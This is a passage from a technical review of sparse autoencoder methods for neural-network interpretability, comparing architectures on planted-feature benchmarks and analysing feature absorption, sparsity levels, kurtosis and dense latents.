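| An SAE for Gemma-2-2b | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 1,963 |

The last row uses the size of an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a small open model from Google. It assumes one feature per latent and 160 active features, and nobody can check either assumption. If both are roughly right, their synthetic data are harder than the real activations in this respect, even though the synthetic data leave out correlation and hierarchy.

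### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on their benchmark: BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU, the older L1 design and Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time. They did not train plain TopK. They used several $L_0$ values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each.

None of the SAEs detected the planted features as well as a supervised classifier. Matryoshka had the highest mean $F_1$ among the SAEs, about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for the logistic classifiers. These averages are not strictly comparable, because each classifier had its own tuned threshold and the classifiers' average covers only the most frequent features, while an SAE's average covers whichever features its latents match.

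Matryoshka also had the best MCC, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance but low MCC and $F_1$. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical $F_1$ scores at $L_0$ values of 20 and 25.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then made each feature's magnitude vary more from one firing to the next, the MCC rose and $F_1$ fell for every architecture. They reason that very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while faint firings are hard to tell apart from interference. A change in the data can therefore improve the learned directions but make the latents less reliable detectors.

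Plain TopK results on the same benchmark come from Korznikov and colleagues, who measured explained variance and mean max cosine similarity:

| Architecture | Mean max cosine, $k$ = 20 | Mean max cosine, $k$ = 100 | Explained variance, $k$ = 20 | Explained variance, $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
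| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

If the SAEs had 3,200 latents, as in the first experiment, most of the 16,384 planted features would have no latent, and the average cosine over all features could not exceed about 0.3. So either the cosines were averaged over latents, or the SAEs were much wider.

TopK scores highest at both settings, but the results do not fit the simplest version of the hard-limit explanation, which is that TopK works well because a tight limit rules out alternatives. If that were right, a limit five times looser should have lowered TopK's score, but the score rose from 0.644 to 0.825. The data has 34 active features on average, so a limit of 20 is too tight, and tightness can help only up to a point.

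Korznikov and colleagues interpret the table as another case of high explained variance masking poor recovery. The absolute numbers support this, but the ranking does not. At $k$ = 20, the four architectures rank in the same order on explained variance and recovery, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would also have meant choosing the one with the best recovery.

Matryoshka's rank is harder to explain. It is last in this table but came first when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their own benchmark. They had modified its auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents, and the two teams may have differed in other training settings. Those settings apparently matter about as much as the choice of architecture, so neither ranking is safe to generalize.

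Korznikov and colleagues also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as trained ones on a real model. That comparison tests the scores used on real models and does not measure how many features TopK recovers. TopK's lead on SynthSAEBench, whose data includes correlated and hierarchical features, suggests that the advantage extends beyond the simplest data.

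### How Matching Pursuit lowers the error without finding features

A TopK encoder computes every pre-activation from the same input, so a latent can fire because of features that other latents already represent. Choosing the latents one after another looks like an obvious remedy. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and works as follows:

1. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, $r_0 = x$.
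2. It projects the residual onto every decoder direction, each of length one, and selects the latent with the largest projection.
3. It adds this projection to the latent's activation and subtracts the corresponding vector from the residual.
4. It repeats the selection and subtraction until it has made $k$ selections.

If $w$ is the direction selected at step $t$, the squared error changes by a simple rule:

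$$\lVert r_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert r_t \rVert^2 - (w^\top r_t)^2$$

The error can never rise, and it falls whenever the selected direction overlaps with the residual, whether or not that direction is a feature.

Suppose the activation is a single planted feature, (1, 0), and the SAE has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The activation's projection on the first direction selected is 0.8, and subtracting it lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.36. The residual, (0.36, −0.48), has a projection of 0.576 on the other direction. Subtracting that lowers the error to 0.03, so two latents that each point 37 degrees away from the feature have removed 97% of the error.

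Such accidental overlaps are larger when the same number of directions share fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best-aligned one has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given residual, so selecting it removes about 1.7% of the remaining squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.22 and the reduction is about 5%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the dimension of their data from 256 to 1,536, with an $L_0$ of 25 for every SAE. As the dimension decreased and the features overlapped more, explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and $F_1$ declined. They conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits the overlaps between features, and that this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat in practice. Matching Pursuit also had to learn its directions in this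 experiment, so selecting features one at a time may still work for reading activations once the correct directions are known.

### What happens when k is too low

Researchers often plot reconstruction error against $L_0$ and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given sparsity, as if any sufficiently small $L_0$ were equally valid. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this assumption with BatchTopK SAEs on small sets of perpendicular features.

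Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first dataset has five features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One of them, $f_0$, tends to fire with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an $L_0$ of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an $L_0$ of 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional $L_0$ because it averages over a batch. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of one another's features. When they made the correlations with $f_0$ negative, the latents took on a negative component of $f_0$.

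A calculation with $k$ = 1 shows why training moves away from the correct solution. Take the inputs that contain $f_1$, and suppose that the latent for $f_1$ occupies the only slot on all of them. On a share $q$ of these inputs $f_0$ is present as well, and both features have a magnitude of 1. If the latent's direction is $f_1 + a f_0$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-a)^2 + (1-q)a^2$$

This error is smallest when $a = q$. For $q = 0.6$, mixing in 0.6 of $f_0$ lowers it from 0.6 to 0.24. In a full SAE, the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can supply the amount of $f_0$ in an average input. The latent then needs to add only the difference between $q$ and that amount, which is positive if the features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. On this account, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", an example from Chanin and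 Garriga-Alonso.

They also built a larger dataset with 50 features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 are active on average. At an $L_0$ of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who relied on a plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct directions. An $L_0$ of 5 damaged every latent. An $L_0$ of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many remained correct. This difference may be why TopK did better on SynthSAEBench with $k$ = 100 than with $k$ = 20, even though 100 is much further from the true average of 34.

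Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but the same pressure should apply to it, even when $k$ is set to the correct average number of features per input. About 44% of inputs in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-rate data contain more than 20 features, so a TopK SAE with $k$ = 20 has too few active latents for those inputs.

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a decoder-based score for finding a suitable $L_0$ without knowing the true features. The experimenter projects a batch of $b$ activations onto all decoder directions and sorts all the projections from largest to smallest. The score is the value at position $n \cdot b$, where $n$ is chosen to be well above any plausible $L_0$. It should be low if each latent represents one feature, because an arbitrary input should then have almost no projection onto most decoder directions, and higher if latents mix features. In the dataset with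 50 features, the score was lowest at the true $L_0$ of 11.

In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the score rose sharply once $L_0$ fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect a concept also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an $L_0$ below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The score can be nearly flat at higher $L_0$, so it is more useful for detecting a very low $L_0$ than for choosing an exact value.

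### How a child feature absorbs its parent's firing

Feature absorption, which kept the dog latent from firing on golden retrievers in the earlier example, also occurs in SAEs trained on planted features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The experimenters then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The two latents concerned changed as follows:

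| Latent | Fires when | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |

The absorbing solution still reconstructs the input perfectly, and its code is sparser. On inputs with both features, the correct solution activates two latents at a strength of 1 each, for an L1 norm of 2. The absorbing solution activates a single latent, whose unit-length direction is the sum of the two features divided by $\sqrt{2}$, at a strength of 1.41, so its L1 norm is also 1.41.

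A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ slots for another feature, which lowers the error when slots are scarce but not when $k$ exceeds the number of active features. This suggests that a higher $k$ should reduce absorption in TopK SAEs, although the L1 experiment cannot confirm it.

Like the dog latent, latent 0 has the right direction but misses a fifth of its feature's occurrences. Latent 1 detects feature 1 perfectly, but its cosine with that feature is 0.71, so feature 1 would count as lost at a threshold of 0.8.

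Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an $F_1$ of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a "starts with S" direction from a supervised classifier, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

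They also checked whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, including hundreds of public ones.

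### Theoretical limits on full recovery

Trained SAEs could fail because of poor optimization, so theorists study what the best possible SAE would recover. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs with ReLU or TopK, no offset, and the same weights for encoding and decoding. The data are activations $x_p = W_p x$, where $x$ contains the true feature magnitudes and the columns of $W_p$ are the feature directions. Full recovery means that the SAE returns $x$, apart from the order of the features and any extra zeros.

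One analysis first assumes that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in some small trained networks. If the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, an SAE with the true directions is then optimal, but its activations can still be wrong. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. When their true magnitudes are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It gives the strongest feature a fifth of its true magnitude and misses the third feature.

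No decoder could avoid this error, because magnitudes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. The information is lost before the SAE receives its input, so the example shows a limit of the data as much as of the SAE.

Another theorem shows that as the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, an SAE with the true directions becomes optimal and also returns the correct magnitudes. If the number of latents equals the number of features, this solution is unique. The result holds because almost every non-empty input then contains a single feature, so nothing interferes with it. The theorem allows more general arrangements than pairs and polygons, but still requires that no two features have a positive overlap.

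Randomly planted directions violate this condition because about half of their overlaps are positive, so the theorems do not directly apply to Korznikov and colleagues' data. TopK's 99.9% recovery on that data, with about 20 features active at once, shows that an SAE can learn the right directions far outside the extremely sparse case. Cui and colleagues show most clearly that correct directions do not guarantee correct activations.

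Korznikov and colleagues also cite older proofs that dictionary learning, the problem of finding directions that give sparse codes, is computationally intractable in general and need not have a unique solution. Those proofs concern the hardest cases, and particular datasets can be much easier.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

A planted-feature test is more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds, because the data are built to suit SAEs. On SynthSAEBench, SAEs fall well short of supervised classifiers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the architectures and their training. They point out that a common explanation for poor results on language models, that the features may not be single directions, doesn't apply to this benchmark.

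A high recovery score on synthetic data cannot show that an SAE has found the features of a real model. TopK's recovery was no longer near-perfect when the firing rates changed within the same generator, even though the directions were still random and the features still independent. A language model could differ from the synthetic data in many more ways.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark is informative about real models because it reproduces several patterns known from them. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite. SAEs also detect concepts less well than supervised classifiers in both, a higher $L_0$ raises recall but lowers precision, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally.

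These similarities are some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations, but some are stronger evidence than others. Almost any detector gains recall and loses precision when it fires more often, so that pattern would probably appear in very different data. The agreement about Matryoshka is more specific, but it depends on training settings, since Matryoshka came last in the runs of Korznikov and colleagues. All five patterns were also known beforehand, so a stronger test would be to predict a new failure from the synthetic data and then find it in a language model. The overfitting of Matching Pursuit comes closest to this, because the benchmark offers an explanation for a result that researchers had already seen on real models.

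Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include in planted-feature tests. Dead latents are an example. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They died because the activations had a large, nearly constant component. Before training, this component gives latents pointing away from it a negative pre-activation on every input, and TopK selects mostly the same few latents every time.

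The size of the constant component relative to the rest of the activation predicted the initial share of dead latents, those that TopK never selected, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 454 combinations of model and layer. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this share on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. The constant offset in SynthSAEBench has a length of only 0.5, while the activations have a mean length of 28, so an SAE could do well on that benchmark and still lose most of its latents on a network like AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues reproduced the failure in synthetic data by adding a large constant component, but they knew to add it because they had studied the real activations.

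## Kurtosis and sparsity of a latent's activations

Researchers can record how each latent's activation varies over many tokens, even in a language model, where they cannot check latents against planted directions. Density is the fraction of tokens on which a latent fires, and kurtosis measures how strongly rare, large values dominate. Computing both takes only a pass over some text, without labels or explanations. In a TopK SAE, however, the choice of $k$ and dictionary width largely determines both numbers, whatever the latents have learned.

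### Which activations the measures include

Let $z(t)$ be a latent's activation on token $t$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $T$ tokens. The measures are

$$\text{density} = \frac{\left|\{t : z(t) > 0\}\right|}{T}, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(\frac{z(t)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(\frac{z(t)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

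A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so subtracting 3 gives it a value of zero. Kurtosis raises each deviation to the fourth power, so a token whose activation is 10 standard deviations from the mean contributes 10,000 times as much as a token one standard deviation away. Skew is positive when the large deviations lie mostly above the mean.

The kurtosis depends heavily on which values the experimenter includes. Suppose a feature adds 5 to a latent's pre-activation on 1% of tokens, and interference from other features adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly as on SynthSAEBench. Suppose also that TopK keeps the latent active on exactly the tokens that contain the feature.

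| Values included | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Pre-activations on all tokens | 3.7 |
| Activations after TopK, including zeros | 110 |
| Activations after TopK, without zeros | 0 |

All three figures describe the same latent, so a kurtosis reported without this detail is impossible to interpret.

Density changes too. With a plain ReLU and no threshold, noise alone would make this latent positive on about half of all tokens. TopK reduces its density to 1% by comparing latents with each other, so the same pre-activation can make the latent fire on a token with few strong features but not on a token with many. A latent's density therefore depends partly on the rest of the dictionary.

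Measuring pre-activations avoids this dependence, but a latent's pre-activation is unconstrained on most tokens because discarded values receive no training signal (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026, *Beyond the Hard Budget*).

### Why a feature direction should have heavy tails

The argument for using kurtosis is that a feature is distributed differently from the interference a latent picks up from other features. The feature is absent on most tokens and strong on a few. The interference is a sum of many small contributions, so if these are independent, it is roughly normal by the central limit theorem. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore expected features to be "notable for their heavy-tailedness".

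A short calculation shows how quickly mixing removes the tails. For independent contributions, variances add up, and so do fourth cumulants (the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance). Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. If a direction mixes $N$ independent features equally, each with excess kurtosis $\kappa$ and variance $v$, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{N \kappa v^2}{(N v)^2} = \frac{\kappa}{N}$$

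A direction that mixes ten features equally has a tenth of the excess kurtosis of a direction that picks out one.

Independent component analysis (ICA), the older method that the mean correlation coefficient comes from, is built on this idea. It first centers the data and rescales them so that every direction has a variance of one, a step called whitening. It then looks for the set of perpendicular directions along which the data are least like a normal distribution.

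After whitening, the kurtosis along a direction is the average fourth power of the values, which links it to the $\ell^4$-norm, the fourth root of a sum of fourth powers. Among codes of the same length, sparse ones have the largest $\ell^4$-norm. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length one, but the fourth powers of their entries sum to 1 and 0.5. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, proved that, for random sparse data, the directions that maximize this norm are very close to the true ones, apart from their order and sign. The proof requires perpendicular directions, with exactly one for each dimension, so it excludes superposition. For dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, Cunningham and colleagues refer to related work by Qu and colleagues (2019).

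Superposition weakens the argument because it adds interference. In the equal-rate data of Korznikov and colleagues, which have 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, pre-activations would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.28 along a true feature direction and about 0.14 along a random one if all magnitudes were 1. TopK nevertheless recovered 99.9% of the true feature directions, so a latent can match a true feature even when its pre-activations are almost normally distributed.

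Results from real language models give the basic idea some support. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per layer. Activations were substantially less normally distributed along the decoder directions of public SAEs than along random directions, although the SAEs were not trained for this. They were even less normally distributed along ICA directions, but this is no reason to prefer ICA, because ICA optimizes the same quantity that the paper compared.

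Liu and Han also measured how much text a direction needs before it activates, and found that the directions with the least normally distributed activations tend to need the least context. A direction for a single word will therefore tend to score higher on non-normality than one for the topic of a paragraph, even if the model uses both. They consider the word-like directions easier to explain from examples, but that doesn't make the decomposition more accurate.

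Unusually long activation vectors can produce heavy tails along a direction even when it represents no feature. Gao and colleagues found that, in most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as those at other tokens. If the values along a direction are normally distributed, but one token in 1,000 has a vector ten times the usual length, the excess kurtosis is about 24, whether the direction is random or meaningful. Liu and Han, like Gao and colleagues, rescale each vector to length one, which removes this effect. Kurtosis values from raw and rescaled activations are therefore not comparable.

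### Kurtosis as a restatement of rarity

After TopK, most of a latent's activations are zero, and the share of zeros nearly determines the kurtosis. Take a latent that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p$, so it deviates from the mean by $1-p$ with probability $p$ and by $-p$ with probability $1-p$. The variance and the fourth central moment are

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

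$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\left[1 - 3p(1-p)\right]$$

Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1 - 6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

For an on-off latent with density $p$, the excess kurtosis is close to $1/p - 5$ when $p$ is small. The skew is $(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the excess kurtosis equals the squared skew minus 2. Both depend only on $p$, so they add no information about the latent beyond its density.

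The last column below gives the excess kurtosis of the pre-activations in the earlier example, where a feature adds 5 to noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Density | Skew, on-off latent | Excess kurtosis, on-off latent | Excess kurtosis, pre-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 | 0.6 |

Rare latents look extreme when kurtosis is measured after TopK, but switching to pre-activations does not solve the problem, because it makes them look as if they respond to almost no feature. A feature present on one token in 1,000 contributes so little to the total variation that the pre-activations look almost normally distributed, even though the feature is easy to detect when it occurs.

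Activations in a real SAE are not all equal. Let $c$ be the value of a rarely firing latent when it is active. Its kurtosis, before subtracting 3, is approximately

$$\text{kurtosis} \approx \frac{1}{p} \cdot \frac{\text{mean}(c^4)}{\text{mean}(c^2)^2}$$

The second factor describes the shape of the non-zero activations. It is 1 if they are all equal, 3 if they follow the positive half of a normal distribution and 6 if they are exponentially distributed. Densities in one SAE can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so $1/p$ usually dominates. To learn something beyond density, an experimenter should report the shape factor or compare only latents of similar density.

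Even pure noise can have a very high kurtosis after selection. Suppose a latent responds to nothing in particular, its pre-activations are normally distributed, and TopK keeps only those more than three standard deviations above the mean. The latent then fires on 0.13% of tokens, and its activations have an excess kurtosis of about 760.

Comparisons between SAEs of different sizes have the same flaw. Exactly $k$ of the $n$ latents fire on each token, so their mean density is $k/n$. With $k$ = 32, going from 2,048 to 32,768 latents lowers the mean density from 1.6% to 0.1%. The excess kurtosis of an on-off latent at the mean density would rise from 59 to 1,019. Gao and colleagues found that the most common density in their SAEs falls as the dictionary grows at fixed $k$.

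This rise does not require better latents. If a wider SAE replaced one good latent with ten copies that each fired on a random tenth of the feature's occurrences, excess kurtosis would rise from 95 to 995, even though each copy would miss the other 90%. The extreme case is the lookup table that Gao and colleagues described, with $k$ = 1 and a separate latent for every activation. On a million distinct activations, each latent would fire once and have a kurtosis of about a million.

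### Correlations with explanation scores

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether kurtosis predicts interpretability. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, not TopK SAEs, on the residual streams of small Pythia models. For each latent, they computed an explanation score, which measures how well a written description predicts the latent's activations. They correlated these scores with four properties of the activations. The correlations pooled latents from all layers and from dictionaries with half to eight times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions.

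The appendix that reports the results contradicts itself. The text gives a correlation of 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, but the table to which it refers gives other values:

| Property of the activations | Correlation in the table | Correlation in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.09 | – |
| Variance | 0.02 | – |
| Skew | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Kurtosis | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The small difference for skew could come from rounding or a slightly different sample. The difference for kurtosis is too large for either explanation, and it makes kurtosis the better predictor in the text but skew the better one in the table. The conclusion is the same whichever is right, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores, and 0.15 for about 2%.

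Even this weak relationship may have causes unrelated to meaning. Cunningham and colleagues did not control for density, which determines most of a sparse latent's kurtosis. Their scores also declined in later layers, so pooling the layers could produce a correlation if kurtosis declined as well. The choice of scoring texts may have contributed too, since half were fragments with especially strong activations and half were random. These halves differ more for heavier-tailed latents, which makes the activations easier to predict from a rough description. However, the procedure skipped latents that varied on fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, probably including those with the highest kurtosis. This narrows the range of kurtosis, which tends to weaken a correlation.

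Comparing latents of equal density makes the comparison fair, but the experimenter also has to choose a range of densities in which the outcome can vary. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, reports that an early comparison of the most and least stable latents, matched on how often they fired, found no difference in interpretability. The matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent had a clear interpretation. The researchers then sampled 150 latents from three bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency.

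### Dense latents

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens are the hardest to judge by these measures. A dense latent looks like a mistake if features are sparse, but it may also correctly represent information that is relevant at almost every token, such as position in the sentence.

Gao and colleagues described a bad solution that an SAE can learn as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, $d$ (768 for GPT-2 small). The SAE can lower its error by learning the $k$ directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis. To detect this, they averaged the density of the $d$ densest latents. Dense solutions appeared at about $k$ = 256 and were pronounced at $k$ = 512, where the latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable.

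Some of that density follows directly from $k$ and the number of latents, $n$. With $n$ = 2,048 and $k$ = 512, the average latent has to fire on 25% of tokens, whatever the latents represent. A fixed cutoff for "dense" is therefore misleading unless the experimenter compares it with $k/n$.

A few dense latents also recur at ordinary values of $k$. When Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents of many GPT-2 small SAEs by hand, they kept finding the same ones:

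| Latent | Approximate density |
|---|---|
| Fires more strongly later in the context | 40% |
| Fires more strongly earlier in the context, except at the first token | 35% |
| Fires very strongly at the first token | 30% |
| Fires most strongly on repetitive text, such as lists of dates | 20% |

TopK seemed to set the two position latents to zero whenever their activations were low, so their true densities may be higher. Together, the four latents use about 1.25 of the $k$ places on an average token.

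The first-token latent shows why density and kurtosis can disagree. Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts, so only 1.6% of tokens come first. If the latent fires on 30% of tokens, about 95% of its firings are on later tokens. Those activations are much weaker and look uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues suspect they are interference. First-token activations are usually between 14.6 and 14.8. If the activation were about 1 when the latent fires on any other token, the excess kurtosis would be about 52, compared with −1.2 for an on-off latent of the same density. Kurtosis is therefore more useful than density for detecting the clear first-token signal, but it doesn't reveal the many false firings.

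Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Gao and colleagues thought that these pairs came from failed optimization, with one latent cancelling false activations of the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, proposed instead that an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent can only have positive activations. They counted latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens as dense. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens had an opposite partner in both encoder and decoder.

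Researchers tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that the dense latents span. When they removed this subspace from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained, the new SAEs had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect, and training the original SAEs for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

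The experiment is good evidence that something in the activations causes the density, but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that each dense latent matches a feature. A subspace in which the activations constantly vary would produce dense latents whether or not their individual directions meant anything. Because dense latents fire together so often, an SAE can reconstruct the subspace equally well with directions that mix the true ones.

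Sun and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from individual latents in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs use JumpReLU instead of TopK. Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context. Others are active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or raise the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In layer 25, 21 of these letter latents were dense. They made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents among 16,384. In a principal-component solution, most of the dictionary's activity would go into high-variance directions, but Sun and colleagues found only one pair of latents that closely followed the first principal component.

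Another group of latents seems to have no fixed meaning. A pair of opposite latents might distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair, a language model could usually tell which of the text's two topics the continuation resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, it was undecided in 2–5% of cases, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The latents could be registers for whichever topic is active, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out an abstract meaning that is hard to put into words.

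More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, so density alone cannot separate good latents from bad ones. Kurtosis cannot either. The most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench has a base probability of 0.4, and an on-off latent that matched such a feature perfectly would have an excess kurtosis of −1.8. A few dense latents in an otherwise sparse dictionary are worth inspecting individually, whereas denser latents across the whole dictionary suggest that $k$ is too large.

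### Sparsity penalties for TopK autoencoders

TopK leaves the values it discards unconstrained, which could be one reason latents fire on unrelated inputs. Jacquier and colleagues tried to reduce these values with two penalties, each applied before TopK selects which values to keep. They tested the penalties on three image models, so the results may not carry over to language.

One penalty is the sum of the positive activations that TopK is about to discard. The other applies to the whole vector of activations $a$ for an image and is the ratio

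$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\lVert a \rVert_2} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

The square of this ratio is an effective number of active latents. It is 4 if four latents are equally active, but only 1.6 if their activations are 10, 1, 1 and 1. It measures how unevenly activity is distributed over the latents on one input, whereas kurtosis is computed for one latent over many inputs. Both penalties skip latents that TopK doesn't select for any image in the batch, because penalizing those latents would kill them.

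Jacquier and colleagues measured coherence with the Monosemanticity Score, introduced by Pach and colleagues in 2025. The score is the average similarity, computed with an image encoder, between pairs of images that activate a latent, with more weight on strongly activating images. On ImageNet, with a supervised image model and $k$ = 32, the penalty on discarded values raised the mean score from 0.35 to 0.47, and the ratio penalty raised it to 0.41. Neither penalty reduced explained variance. For SigLIP2, another image model, the penalty on discarded values raised the score only from 0.586 to 0.594.

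Jacquier and colleagues compared SAEs with the same $k$ and $n$, so a lower mean density cannot explain the gains. A change in how density is spread over the latents still could, and their second measure, class purity, shows why this matters. Purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, so a latent that fires on 195 images cannot have a purity above 50/195, or 0.26. With 8,192 latents, the figures for the supervised model are:

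| $k$ | Images per latent, on average | Highest purity at that density | Purity without penalty | Purity with penalty on discarded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 195 | 0.256 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 64 | 391 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.174 |
| 128 | 781 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

Without a penalty, as $k$ increases, purity falls almost exactly as the ceiling does, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the latents became less coherent. With the penalty, average purity is above the ceiling for a latent of average density, which is possible only if many latents fire much less often than average. Some of the improvement may therefore come from density being spread more unevenly across latents. Comparing latents of equal density with and without the penalty would show whether it does.

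### Coherence of the activation set

Scores based on image similarity also depend on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images from a varied set was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A latent that fired on random images would thus have a Monosemanticity Score of about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3.

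Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its mean activation in the training data. For two images with active sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and latents 1, 2, 5 and 6 on another, the images share two of six latents, so the index is 0.33. A latent's score is the average index over pairs of images that activate it, estimated from up to 1,000 pairs. The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings should fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a latent with several meanings would fire alongside a more varied set of latents.

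Filus and Pokuciński tested TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, again only for models that process images. In TopK SAEs, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.77–0.92 for DINOv3 and 0.47–0.86 for CLIP, where similarity is least reliable. Across all SAEs, latents with higher Tversky scores tended to fire on images with less varied embeddings.

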